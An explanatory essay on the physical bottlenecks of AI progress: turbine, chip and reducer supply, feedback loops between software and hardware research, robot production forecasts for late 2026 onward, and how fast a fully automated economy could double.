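Suppose AI companies wanted to add 100 gigawatts of data centers in one year, all powered by gas turbines. The table assumes large 200-megawatt transformers, with one spare for every five, and electrical equipment in prefabricated two-megawatt blocks, a size Patel mentions. The cost and lithography figures use Patel's estimates of $50 billion and 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt.

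| Needed for 100 gigawatts | For comparison |
|---|---|
| 100 GW of gas turbines | About 45 GW a year from the three main makers |
| 600 large transformers | Enough for several hundred GW of new solar and wind power a year |
| 50,000 electrical blocks | 137 a day |
| Construction of 100 GW of sites | About 20 GW in the US in 2026 |
| 350 EUV machines working all year | About 395 in use at the end of 2026 |
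| $5 trillion | Up to $740 billion from the four largest investors in 2026 |

The worst equipment shortage is in turbines. Filling the order would take the three companies' entire output for more than two years. Filling it with only the 90-megawatt Belfort model would take about 1,100 turbines, roughly as many of that type as GE Vernova has ever made. A site without a grid connection would need perhaps another 20% as spares.

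The overall supply of transformers looks like less of a constraint, because manufacturers already make them for every solar and wind farm. But the largest ones are made to order, and trade restrictions could keep buyers from using spare manufacturing capacity in other countries.

Solar power would avoid the turbine problem, but battery supply would become a problem instead. Supplying a hundred gigawatts would take about 400 gigawatts of panels, which the world's factories could already make in a year, and 1,600 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which is on the order of a year's world production. Combining turbines, engines, solar and flexible grid connections would be much more feasible than relying on any one of them.

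### Do power or chips run out first?

In 2024 many people in the industry expected power to be a tighter limit than chips. Patel argued in March 2026 that the main limit had moved to chips, mostly logic and memory. Memory prices have tripled, which supports his argument, as does the pace of construction. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Those rates imply that the largest sites get about 40% more computing from each watt every year, which reduces the need for new power plants.

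The case for power as the bottleneck is that the averages hide delays. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that some cloud companies were delivering less computing capacity than they had promised because their data centers were late. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) describes growing problems with power and equipment, even though developers proposed 84 new sites above 100 megawatts in the first half of the year. The queue for turbines kept growing during 2026 despite higher output. S&P Global reported in June that Siemens Energy saw its market as limited by supply, with slots for 2029 and 2030 filling quickly.

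Chips are probably the tighter limit today, because no amount of money will quickly produce more EUV machines, whereas AI companies can get around the turbine shortage by paying more, and can also outbid other turbine buyers. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said that data center demand had already led other customers to delay their decisions.

Turbine production limits this option. If all three turbine makers raised output by half by 2030, as GE Vernova plans to, they would make just under 70 gigawatts a year. Patel's ceiling for AI chip production that year is 200 gigawatts. AI would need to get most of its new electricity from sources other than large gas turbines well before chip production reached that ceiling.

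### What automation could speed up

AI could shorten the grid studies and much of the engineering design. The scarcest workers on site are often electricians and pipefitters. Companies already reduce the need for them by assembling whole rows of servers, with cooling and power equipment, in factories. Robots could do this repetitive factory work sooner than varied construction work. If robots also did the installation around the clock, the 150 days between completing the roof and first operation might fall to two or three months.

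Beyond that, the equipment has to arrive sooner, so turbine factories would need to grow first. GE Vernova plans to go from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to 30 in 2030, which is about 11% growth a year, slower than the expected growth in the number of EUV machines. The three makers would have to grow by 22% a year to reach 100 gigawatts in 2030. That seems possible even without robots. Utility Dive reported in 2025 that GE Vernova had increased output by adding workers and machines to its existing factories. Growth is also slow partly because the makers are cautious. An analyst quoted by Jaffe thought that even the 30-gigawatt plan depended on firm orders in later years.

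Faster growth would require more specialized turbine parts, especially heat-resistant blades, which only a few foundries make. Battery factories might be a better place to start. Their lines are already highly automated and make large numbers of identical cells, so robots could help build more battery factories more easily than more turbine foundries.

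## How much could hardware add once software gains slow?

On Earth, hardware could eventually raise AI's effective compute by about 11 orders of magnitude, almost as much as software could. It could also make progress accelerate if the software loop were too weak to do so by itself. But better chips reach AI researchers much later than better software does, so progress could slow for years between a burst of software gains and the hardware gains that follow.

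### Why returns add

Effective compute is the product of three things:

$$C = S \times P \times N$$

Here *S* is software efficiency, *P* is performance per chip and *N* is the number of chips. Doubling any of them doubles effective compute and roughly doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run.

Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chip technology, the number of chips stays fixed, and *r* is 0.6 in each field. Doubling cumulative software research then makes software 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as efficient. If nothing else improved, the AI workforce would grow only 1.52-fold, too little to do twice as much research in the same time. The software loop would therefore fade, and so would the chip-technology loop if only chip technology improved.

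When AI improves both, doubling the research in each field multiplies the workforce by:

$$2^{0.6} \times 2^{0.6} = 2^{1.2} \approx 2.3$$

The exponents add to a combined *r* of 1.2, so the workforce now grows faster than the amount of research it has to do, and progress accelerates. Each doubling of effective compute takes 0.89 times as long as the last, compared with 1.59 times if AI improved only one of the fields. This holds however developers divide the AI workforce between the two fields, as long as both groups keep growing together.

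*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a more general version of this rule. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link can make the whole loop weak. The strengths of separate loops are added together, which means that even a weak loop contributes something to the total.

### What delays do to the total

The calculation above assumes that new chips arrive as soon as AI designs them. The table instead assumes that chip improvements take two years to take effect, while software improvements take effect at once. It shows the growth rate of software efficiency compared with its starting rate. In both fields *r* is still 0.6, and at the starting rate, cumulative research would double in a year.

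| Years since AI took over research | No delay | Two-year chip delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| 8 | Infinite | 1.1 |

Growth becomes infinite after about seven years if there is no delay. A delay makes progress slow down for the first two years, because only software is improving, and progress takes almost seven years to return to its starting rate. In reality the slump would be milder, because already-designed chips would keep arriving. But even if the combined *r* is above 1, progress could be slow for several years before it speeds up.

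*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that this problem is general. Ord defines a feedback loop's generation time as the time it takes to go around the loop once, and finds that growth can't become infinite on a particular date unless the generation time rapidly shrinks toward zero. Many takeoff models have such a date and predict extremely fast progress near it, though nobody expects growth to be literally infinite. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it is much less abrupt.

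### Is software strong enough alone?

Software progress may accelerate even without more hardware. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects estimates of *r* for several kinds of software: 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a common optimization method) and 1.4 for training image-recognition models. These estimates only cover gains from doing the same task with less computing power. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate *r* at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, after also allowing for AI learning to do new tasks, which raises *r*, and for limited computing power for experiments, which lowers it.

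Newer estimates of *r* are similar or a little higher. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38.

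The estimates of *r* could also be too high because AI companies were rapidly adding chips during the years studied. Some of the apparent software progress may have depended on those chips, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, so they could instead be too low.

These figures describe a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that, at present, a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities raises research productivity by about 9%. That increase would have to be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating by itself. The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It also finds that the effect has been getting stronger.

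### The odds of acceleration

Forethought gives these rough chances that AI progress would accelerate after AI has taken over the relevant work:

| Loop | By itself | Together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerated by itself would be about 83%. The chance that they accelerated together should be even higher, because two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can do so in combination. Forethought's estimate is lower, at 75%, because some problems would weaken both loops, such as greater intelligence not helping much with research.

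For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start from the historical *r* of about 5 and count 60% of research input as mental work, which gives 3. They double this to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable AI, then reduce it to about 4 because returns are falling. The doubling seems the least certain step. Without it, the result would be about 2, still enough for acceleration.

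The odds for chip production are higher because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many fabs. That puts *r* at about 1 before anyone improves the robots, so even modest returns from software or chip technology bring the total above 1.

All these odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so Forethought considers the true chances lower. They also don't cover how soon progress would accelerate. A 90% chance that all three loops together would eventually accelerate still allows for ten slow years of building fabs first.

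### More chips also mean more experiments

Hardware helps software research directly, because AI companies test new ideas by training models that use them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and only 10% to the final training of models it released.

As in chip research, extra AI researchers help less if the number of experiments stays the same. Suppose thinking and experiments each make up half of the input to software research, and *r* is 1.6 when both grow. If only the number of researchers grows, *r* falls to 0.8, so the software loop would fade on a fixed stock of chips. More chips allow both more researchers and more experiments, so a growing stock could keep the loop going.

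Researchers disagree about how much experiments limit progress. Small experiments may not show what will work in the largest models. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale but relatively small ones at small scale. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help experiments catch up, because they would make the largest runs more powerful by the same factor.

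The limit may not be tight, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and a huge AI workforce might get much better at this. It could also look for improvements that need few experiments or none. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well labor can substitute for experiments from how companies responded when the relative price of the two changed, but their results were inconclusive.

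OpenAI spent a large share of its computing power on research, which suggests that experiments are valuable, but it made that choice when skilled researchers were scarce. With millions of AIs doing research, computing power for experiments would probably become scarcer than researchers. If so, chip supply would affect AI progress well before software reached any physical limit.

### How far away are the physical limits?

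Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude and chip technology by about 6. Chip production on Earth could add another 5. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains where such figures come from.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations while the person grows up and learns. If developers need 10^29 to train the first AI as capable as the best people, that AI learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching human efficiency would be a gain of 5 orders of magnitude. Software might then become more efficient than the brain, because people spend little of their time on focused study and evolution had to fit the brain inside a skull. Davidson and colleagues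 guess that this adds between 4 and 12 orders of magnitude, for a middle estimate of 13 in total. Forethought's later essay lowers the middle estimate to 12.

The software limit is the most speculative of the three. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases its estimate of gains beyond the brain on interviews in which people guessed how large those gains could be. The estimate could easily be off by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

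The estimate for chip technology is based on calculations per joule of energy. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, a joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. A simple calculation with 8-bit numbers erases roughly ten bits, so the limit is about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

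Only about 2 of these orders of magnitude are within reach of current chip technology, where Epoch AI sees room for a 200-fold improvement. The rest would require a fundamentally different kind of chip. Landauer's limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, so the final limit could be higher if engineers can make reversible computing work.

For chip production, Davidson and colleagues ask how much energy chips could use. They estimated in early 2025 that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that its share could rise 100-fold, to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now:

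$$100 \times 3{,}000 = 300{,}000$$

That is a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another 9.

AI has already used up some of this room. Its data centers can now draw roughly 45 gigawatts, more than 1% of the world's average electricity use of roughly 3,500 gigawatts. Reaching 10–30% would take only an 8- to 23-fold increase. Multiplying that by 3,000 still gives between 4 and 5 orders of magnitude, so the estimate holds up fairly well. Nearly all the remaining room comes from assuming that the world can greatly expand its energy supply.

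If capabilities keep responding to effective compute as they have so far, 11 orders of magnitude from hardware would produce about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Sales of AI computing power have recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate an increase this large would take about 28 years. Hardware could add a lot within a few years only if its growth accelerated.

### Three ways it could go

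Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible.

In the gradual scenario, progress accelerates only as AI and robots build more fabs. Progress is slow at first, but the physical limits are far enough away that effective compute eventually doubles every few months or faster.

In the bumpy scenario, AI takes over software research and progress becomes very fast, but the gains slow down after about 3 orders of magnitude. AI companies then have far better AI but far too few chips. If hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the next 3 orders of magnitude would take about seven and a half years. Hardware growth would probably speed up, since much more capable AI would be working on it, but people would see a clear slowdown first.

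In the rapid scenario, software improves by 6 or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI shortens hardware delays before progress slows noticeably.

The rapid scenario is hard to reconcile with how long fabs take to build. Even under generous assumptions about robots, a new fab would need more than two years to go from the start of construction to full output. For the rapid scenario to happen, AI would have to get much more out of existing fabs or find a very different way to make chips. An AI with a million times today's effective compute might manage that, but the bumpy scenario seems more likely if software gains end within a year or two.

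### Takeoff models with hardware

Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's *GATE* both divide software and hardware research into many tasks, which AI gradually takes over. Davidson's model leaves out the delay before people use a new AI. *GATE* represents delays as extra costs, which make it more expensive to expand computing power or other capital quickly. These costs slow growth, but investors in the model can overcome the delays by spending more, whereas in reality no amount of money could open a new fab within a month.

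Greenblatt, who reviewed *GATE* for Epoch AI, thought it was better than earlier models at showing how companies could invest money earned from AI in more fabs. Epoch AI also ran a version in which investors are uncertain and workers can't easily change jobs. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* concluded that explosive growth could happen in a wider range of scenarios than the group had expected. But *GATE* mainly covers the period before full automation. After that point, it stops using computing power to train AI, so it is a poor guide to the later stages of a takeoff.

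*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* presents a simple simulation in which growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Ord argues that any fixed minimum delay in the feedback loop would rule out infinite growth, though growth could still be very fast.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on how soon AI automates coding and develops good research judgment. It takes the growth of computing power as given, so AI in the model can't speed up chip research or build fabs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of that model's 33 and assumes computing power keeps growing at its current rate. By 2035, most of its simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output.

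Leaving out the hardware loops makes little difference to a forecast of the first year after AI automates research, because few chips designed or built by AI would have arrived by then. Over ten years, the omission could make the progress these models forecast far too slow.

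## Could robots build the factories that make more robots?

Robots could in principle build everything that goes into making more robots, but at the end of 2026 they still fail at too many ordinary tasks to do so without people. If they became good enough within the next year or two to replace most manual workers, manufacturers could probably make a few million humanoid robots a year by 2030. At first, a shortage of precision gears and finished factories would limit production more than a shortage of workers, so using robots to build robots would make a big difference only later.

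### From von Neumann to the lunar factory

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine follows a set of instructions to build a second machine, then copies the instructions and attaches the copy to the new machine. But von Neumann assumed a supply of ready-made parts, so the machine never had to make any.

A 1980 NASA study proposed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and build a second factory in about a year. Its machines could copy themselves only by working together. Mining robots would supply a refinery, the refinery would supply a workshop, and the workshop would make parts for new mining robots, refineries and workshops.

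The team used "closure" to mean the share of its own needs that such a system can meet. Studies of space manufacturing at the time suggested that 90–96% closure was possible. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as computer chips and precision bearings, which weigh little but are very hard to make.

Those last few percent can limit how fast the whole system grows. Suppose each new 100-ton factory on the Moon needs 4 tons of parts from Earth, and rockets deliver 40 tons a year. The number of factories can double from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, but after that it grows by only ten a year. Growth would stop compounding until people sent more rockets or the factories could make chips.

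Earth's economy as a whole already makes all its own parts, including chips, but it can't manufacture workers. If robots could do 90% of the work, the same number of people could support up to ten times as much production. A shortage of people would then stop the growth, much as a shortage of chips would on the Moon.

In a 2023 interview, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that AI could first direct people in today's factories, including converted car plants, and then use the robots they made to build more. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the process into three stages.

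### Three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human labor. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives them advice as they work, improves the factory's processes and coordinates large projects. This needs no new robots, so it could start soon after AI masters mental work, if workers and regulators accept it.

In the second stage, robots gradually take over physical work until factories can run and reproduce without people. As in the NASA design, the whole network of factories copies itself. Many of the first robots may be humanoid because people designed today's equipment for human bodies, but Forethought expects more specialized machines to replace them. It tentatively estimates that the number of robots might at first double about once a year.

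The third stage, nanotechnology, is much more speculative and would use extremely small machines to build larger things. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones, and Forethought thinks the supply of physical labor might eventually double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats can. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce within days, but not that anything so small and fast to reproduce could build something as large as a power station.

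### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

Forethought estimates that the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold. AI would make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

The first factor is based partly on wages, since US laborers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. But higher pay may just reflect an expensive city, dangerous work or union membership. Studies of output within firms are better evidence, and they suggest that roughly the top worker in 700 produces 1.5 to 2 times the average. AI would have to bring the average worker up to that level through advice. The true gap could be larger if a few workers are far better than a bell curve would predict, though on many production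 lines the machines set the pace.

The factor of 3 for firms is harder to defend. The studies behind it imply values from 1.7 to 3.7. Firm productivity usually means sales compared with inputs, so a company with a strong brand can look productive because it charges more. The top firms also tend to have better equipment, which advice can't supply, and better workers, whom Forethought has already counted in the first factor.

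A rich country where most people work in offices might be able to double its manual workforce. Worldwide, manual workers far outnumber office workers, so there are too few office workers to double the manual workforce by switching jobs. Doubling the number of workers would also less than double output unless factories had more machines for them or ran more shifts.

With the low end of the first two ranges, and a guess that the manual workforce grows by 30%, the combined multiplier is 1.5 × 1.7 × 1.3, or about 3.3. That would still be a very large one-time gain. Going from 3.3 to 10 takes about 1.6 doublings, so if output later doubled every year, the lower figure would delay the process by about 1.6 years.

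### What robots can do in late 2026

Robot skill has improved very quickly this autumn. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks how often the best robot-control program outscores a leading program from 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, but have doubled every five weeks since September. On five long-running benchmarks, the best program now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Most of the recent jump came from two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the pace may not last.

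Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. Over ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt to fit a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The laundry result is relevant to robot factories because robots contain many cables and hoses, which also bend.

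Other systems use separate models for planning and movement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning camera images and instructions into movements. According to ifeng's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, while the model it was compared with never did. It took a hanging mug down and placed it on a table 75% of the time, compared with 29% for the other model, but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time.

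Google DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, but ifeng's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or the speed of the line. If 96% is the success rate for each bracket, all ten brackets in a set of ten would be correct about two-thirds of the time.

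Fine movement has been a particular weakness of general language models. In earlier tests by Anthropic, they mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller trained for movement. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four leading models beat specialized robot programs at following instructions and judging positions, but lost to the best specialized program at jobs like opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognized a pot but held it awkwardly until someone told it to grip the handles. The newest models have since overtaken specialized programs in Playground's overall ranking.

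Robots controlled by language models are still slow and expensive. On one benchmark with real robots, the best model completes a tenth of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. That money would pay a laborer earning $26 an hour for more than four hours of work. Playground calculates that if progress continued for a year at the pace seen since September, the best model would complete nine-tenths of these tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter.

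Robots have beaten expectations before. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the person who devised a set of hard dexterity tests said that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to require a sense of force. Robots learned to do both from camera images, after people demonstrated the tasks hundreds of times. But few robots at work have such skills yet. Parada (2026) wrote in July, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, that most robots do narrow, repetitive jobs and either follow a fixed program or have a human operator.

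### How many robots can manufacturers make?

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Manufacturers made far more robotic arms, about 570,000, but arm production doubles only about every eight years. Epoch AI cautions that people bought most humanoids for research or marketing, so the rapid growth in humanoid production is a poor guide to sales of useful robots.

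Output in 2026 has grown nearly as fast. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times Epoch AI's figure for 2025, compared with four times if output had doubled every six months.

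However, the counts are unreliable. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, while another firm counted 19,100. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report that puts shipments from China alone above 40,000 and claims that humanoids have moved past small trials into routine use. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, gives the same count but describes robots working on trial factory lines.

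Precision reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint, would probably run short first. Epoch AI assumes that a fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. That is three doublings above the rate of humanoid production in the third quarter of 2026.

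More dexterous robots would reach the limit sooner. Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Epoch AI estimates that hands like these could triple the number of reducers per robot. However, better software has often let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

Reducers are also much easier to make than chips, since their parts have to be accurate to micrometers, not nanometers, and the factories need no cleanrooms. Epoch AI expects output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. It thinks output could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

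Manufacturers would need new robot factories as well. These take six to nine months to build in China at the fastest, more often 10 to 12, and at least two years in most Western countries. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to 10 months.

Epoch AI thinks that if robots became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027 and demand exploded, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, especially with reducers.

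The forecast doesn't account for robots building robots, or for any help from superintelligent AI. Robot labor may not make much difference to producing the first few million robots. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers in total. Even with 120,000 workers, that is more than 80 robots per worker each year. Robots could help more by building the factories faster and staffing the parts suppliers, but there would first have to be many of them.

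### A billion robots a year

The writer Benjamin Todd gets a far higher number in *How quickly could robots scale up?* by supposing that car companies switch to making robots, as they switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. Todd starts from about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. If the converted factories produced half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years.

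Factory floor space is probably a better basis for the comparison than weight. Epoch AI estimates that a robot factory makes about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, while a car factory makes about 0.1 cars. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield around 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. Robot factories may produce more per square foot with experience, but a billion robots would also need 2,000 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers.

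A reader of Todd's essay raised a similar objection, arguing that electric cars are simple and tolerate errors, whereas complex machines with many precise joints need careful calibration and are still largely handmade. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. That looks too pessimistic for basic humanoids, since factories already ship tens of thousands of them, but it may be more realistic for robots with hands as good as a person's.

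Todd also gives a slower scenario, in which companies can't use car factories and output doubles once a year. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would then take 17 years, or 14 if starting from the latest quarterly rate.

Todd guesses that superintelligent AI would make the expansion of robot production 2 to 10 times as fast as past expansions. One commenter guessed that production could reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. In that scenario, the AI studies the records of companies such as Tesla and SpaceX, takes a week to plan how to refit existing factories, and has them making robots at a rate of a million a year six months later.

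Building the first million robots is conceivable, because it requires about 16 times the present production rate and roughly twice the present supply of reducers. A further thousandfold increase in the remaining six months is much harder to believe. Refitting a car plant now takes at least six months, and refitting every car plant would not provide enough floor space. The AI would have to invent both a robot that needs few precision parts and a far more compact way to make it. Perhaps it could, but that is a guess with little basis in how companies make robots today.

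The difference between a few million and a billion robots matters a great deal for the industrial explosion. Todd assumes that a robot working around the clock lasts three years. If factories made 10 million a year, the world would eventually have 30 million robots, which could do the work of about 90 million people if each robot covered three shifts. That is a few percent of the billions of people who do physical jobs.

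### Do factories need humanoids?

The number of humanoids may be a poor measure of how far machines can replace physical labor. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* that humanoids are too expensive, clumsy and slow for mass production. Simple machines that repeat a single motion already make most of the movements in a modern factory.

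Drexler gives the example of a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A thousand general-purpose robots could each make the whole product, or the product could pass along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as much per dollar.

The hard part is designing and building so many special devices. Drexler therefore expects the biggest gains to come when AI automates machine design, while computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers make the parts. As early evidence, he cites a Chinese company that was developing a chess-playing robot. The robot's arm would have pushed the price to around $40,000, but the company says AI-assisted engineering cut the cost to $1,000.

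This is a strong argument about running factories, and it fits the Samsung engineer's doubts about humanoids in fabs. Devices that make one simple motion could also get around the reducer shortage, because they may not need precision gears.

Flexible robots would matter more for building factories if industry grew much faster than it does now. If the number of factories doubled every year, half would always be less than a year old, and much of the world's physical work would consist of pouring foundations, installing machines and connecting cables in places that no one had designed for robots. Drexler considers flexible robots relatively unimportant because tasks such as assembling a one-off machine are rare, which is true when industry grows by a few percent a year.

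## How fast could a fully automated economy double in size?

If machines could do all the work, physical output could probably double every one to two years, even with today's production methods. The first doubling would take longer, perhaps four or five years, because too little of today's economy is devoted to building machines and power plants. Many economists forecast much slower growth, mostly because they doubt that machines will do all the work any time soon.

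### Two quick estimates

In 2025 Forethought made two rough estimates of how fast robots and factories could multiply if AI could operate robots as well as people use their own bodies. Both assume today's machinery.

The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only more buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to double what they had. Forethought then lengthens this estimate because complex factories often take more than a year to build and robot labor isn't free, and shortens it because factories without people can run day and night. It also guesses that AI control could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to a year or less.

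The calculation leaves out two effects that largely offset each other. New factories can start producing before the two years are up, which cuts the doubling time to 1.4 years. But old factories wear out, and if a tenth of them did so each year, the doubling time would rise back to 1.8 years. The gain from AI control is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has measured it.

The second estimate is based on how long a robot takes to earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could do six times as much work, because it would work around the clock and be twice as productive as an average worker. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

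Doubling every five months is too fast, because a robot's price today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Manufacturers might recover that cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, they would have to recover it in one, and the factory cost included in each robot's price would rise tenfold. Doubling every five months would also require building factories in weeks. Forethought therefore lengthens its estimate to one or two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI could do the mental work that goes into making robots. It is less confident in this estimate than in the first, and in an appendix it concludes that early doublings would take "a few years".

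Binder calculates an even shorter payback time of six weeks, for a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour. But the economy couldn't double in six weeks, because it would also have to multiply the buildings, tools, steel and electricity that the robots need.

### Input-output tables

Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry. The entry for aluminum smelting, for example, includes the ore and electricity that smelters use. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the US would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The US government now compiles detailed tables from a survey of businesses every five years. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

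These tables make it possible to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. Suppose an economy makes only machines and power plants. Producing one unit of either per year ties up one machine and half a power plant. If the economy makes *m* machines and *p* power plants a year, it needs a stock of *m* + *p* machines and half as many plants. For both stocks to grow at rate *g*, annual output has to be:

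$$m = g(m+p), \qquad p = 0.5\,g(m+p)$$

Adding the two equations gives *m* + *p* = 1.5*g*(*m* + *p*), so *g* is 1/1.5, or 0.67 a year. At that rate, the economy doubles in 12.5 months. The equations also require the economy to make two machines for every power plant. If a tenth of the equipment wore out each year, replacing it would lower growth by 0.1, to 0.57 a year.

A calculation for a real economy also includes materials that production uses up, such as ore and fuel:

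$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. Per unit of output, *A* gives the materials each industry uses, *D* the equipment it has to replace, and *B* the buildings and equipment it needs in place. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

### A balanced economy doubles in about a year

In the first part of a 2026 series, Binder calculated this rate for 398 sectors of the US economy, using tables for 2017. Binder added an industry that makes robots and another that runs data centers, then included in every other industry's inputs the robots and computing that would replace its workers.

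With factories running as they do now, this economy could double in 15 months, a continuous growth rate of 0.56 a year. At emergency utilization, a measure of what factories could keep producing in a national emergency, it could double in 10.5 months, a rate of 0.79 a year. Binder got similar results from less detailed tables for other rich countries.

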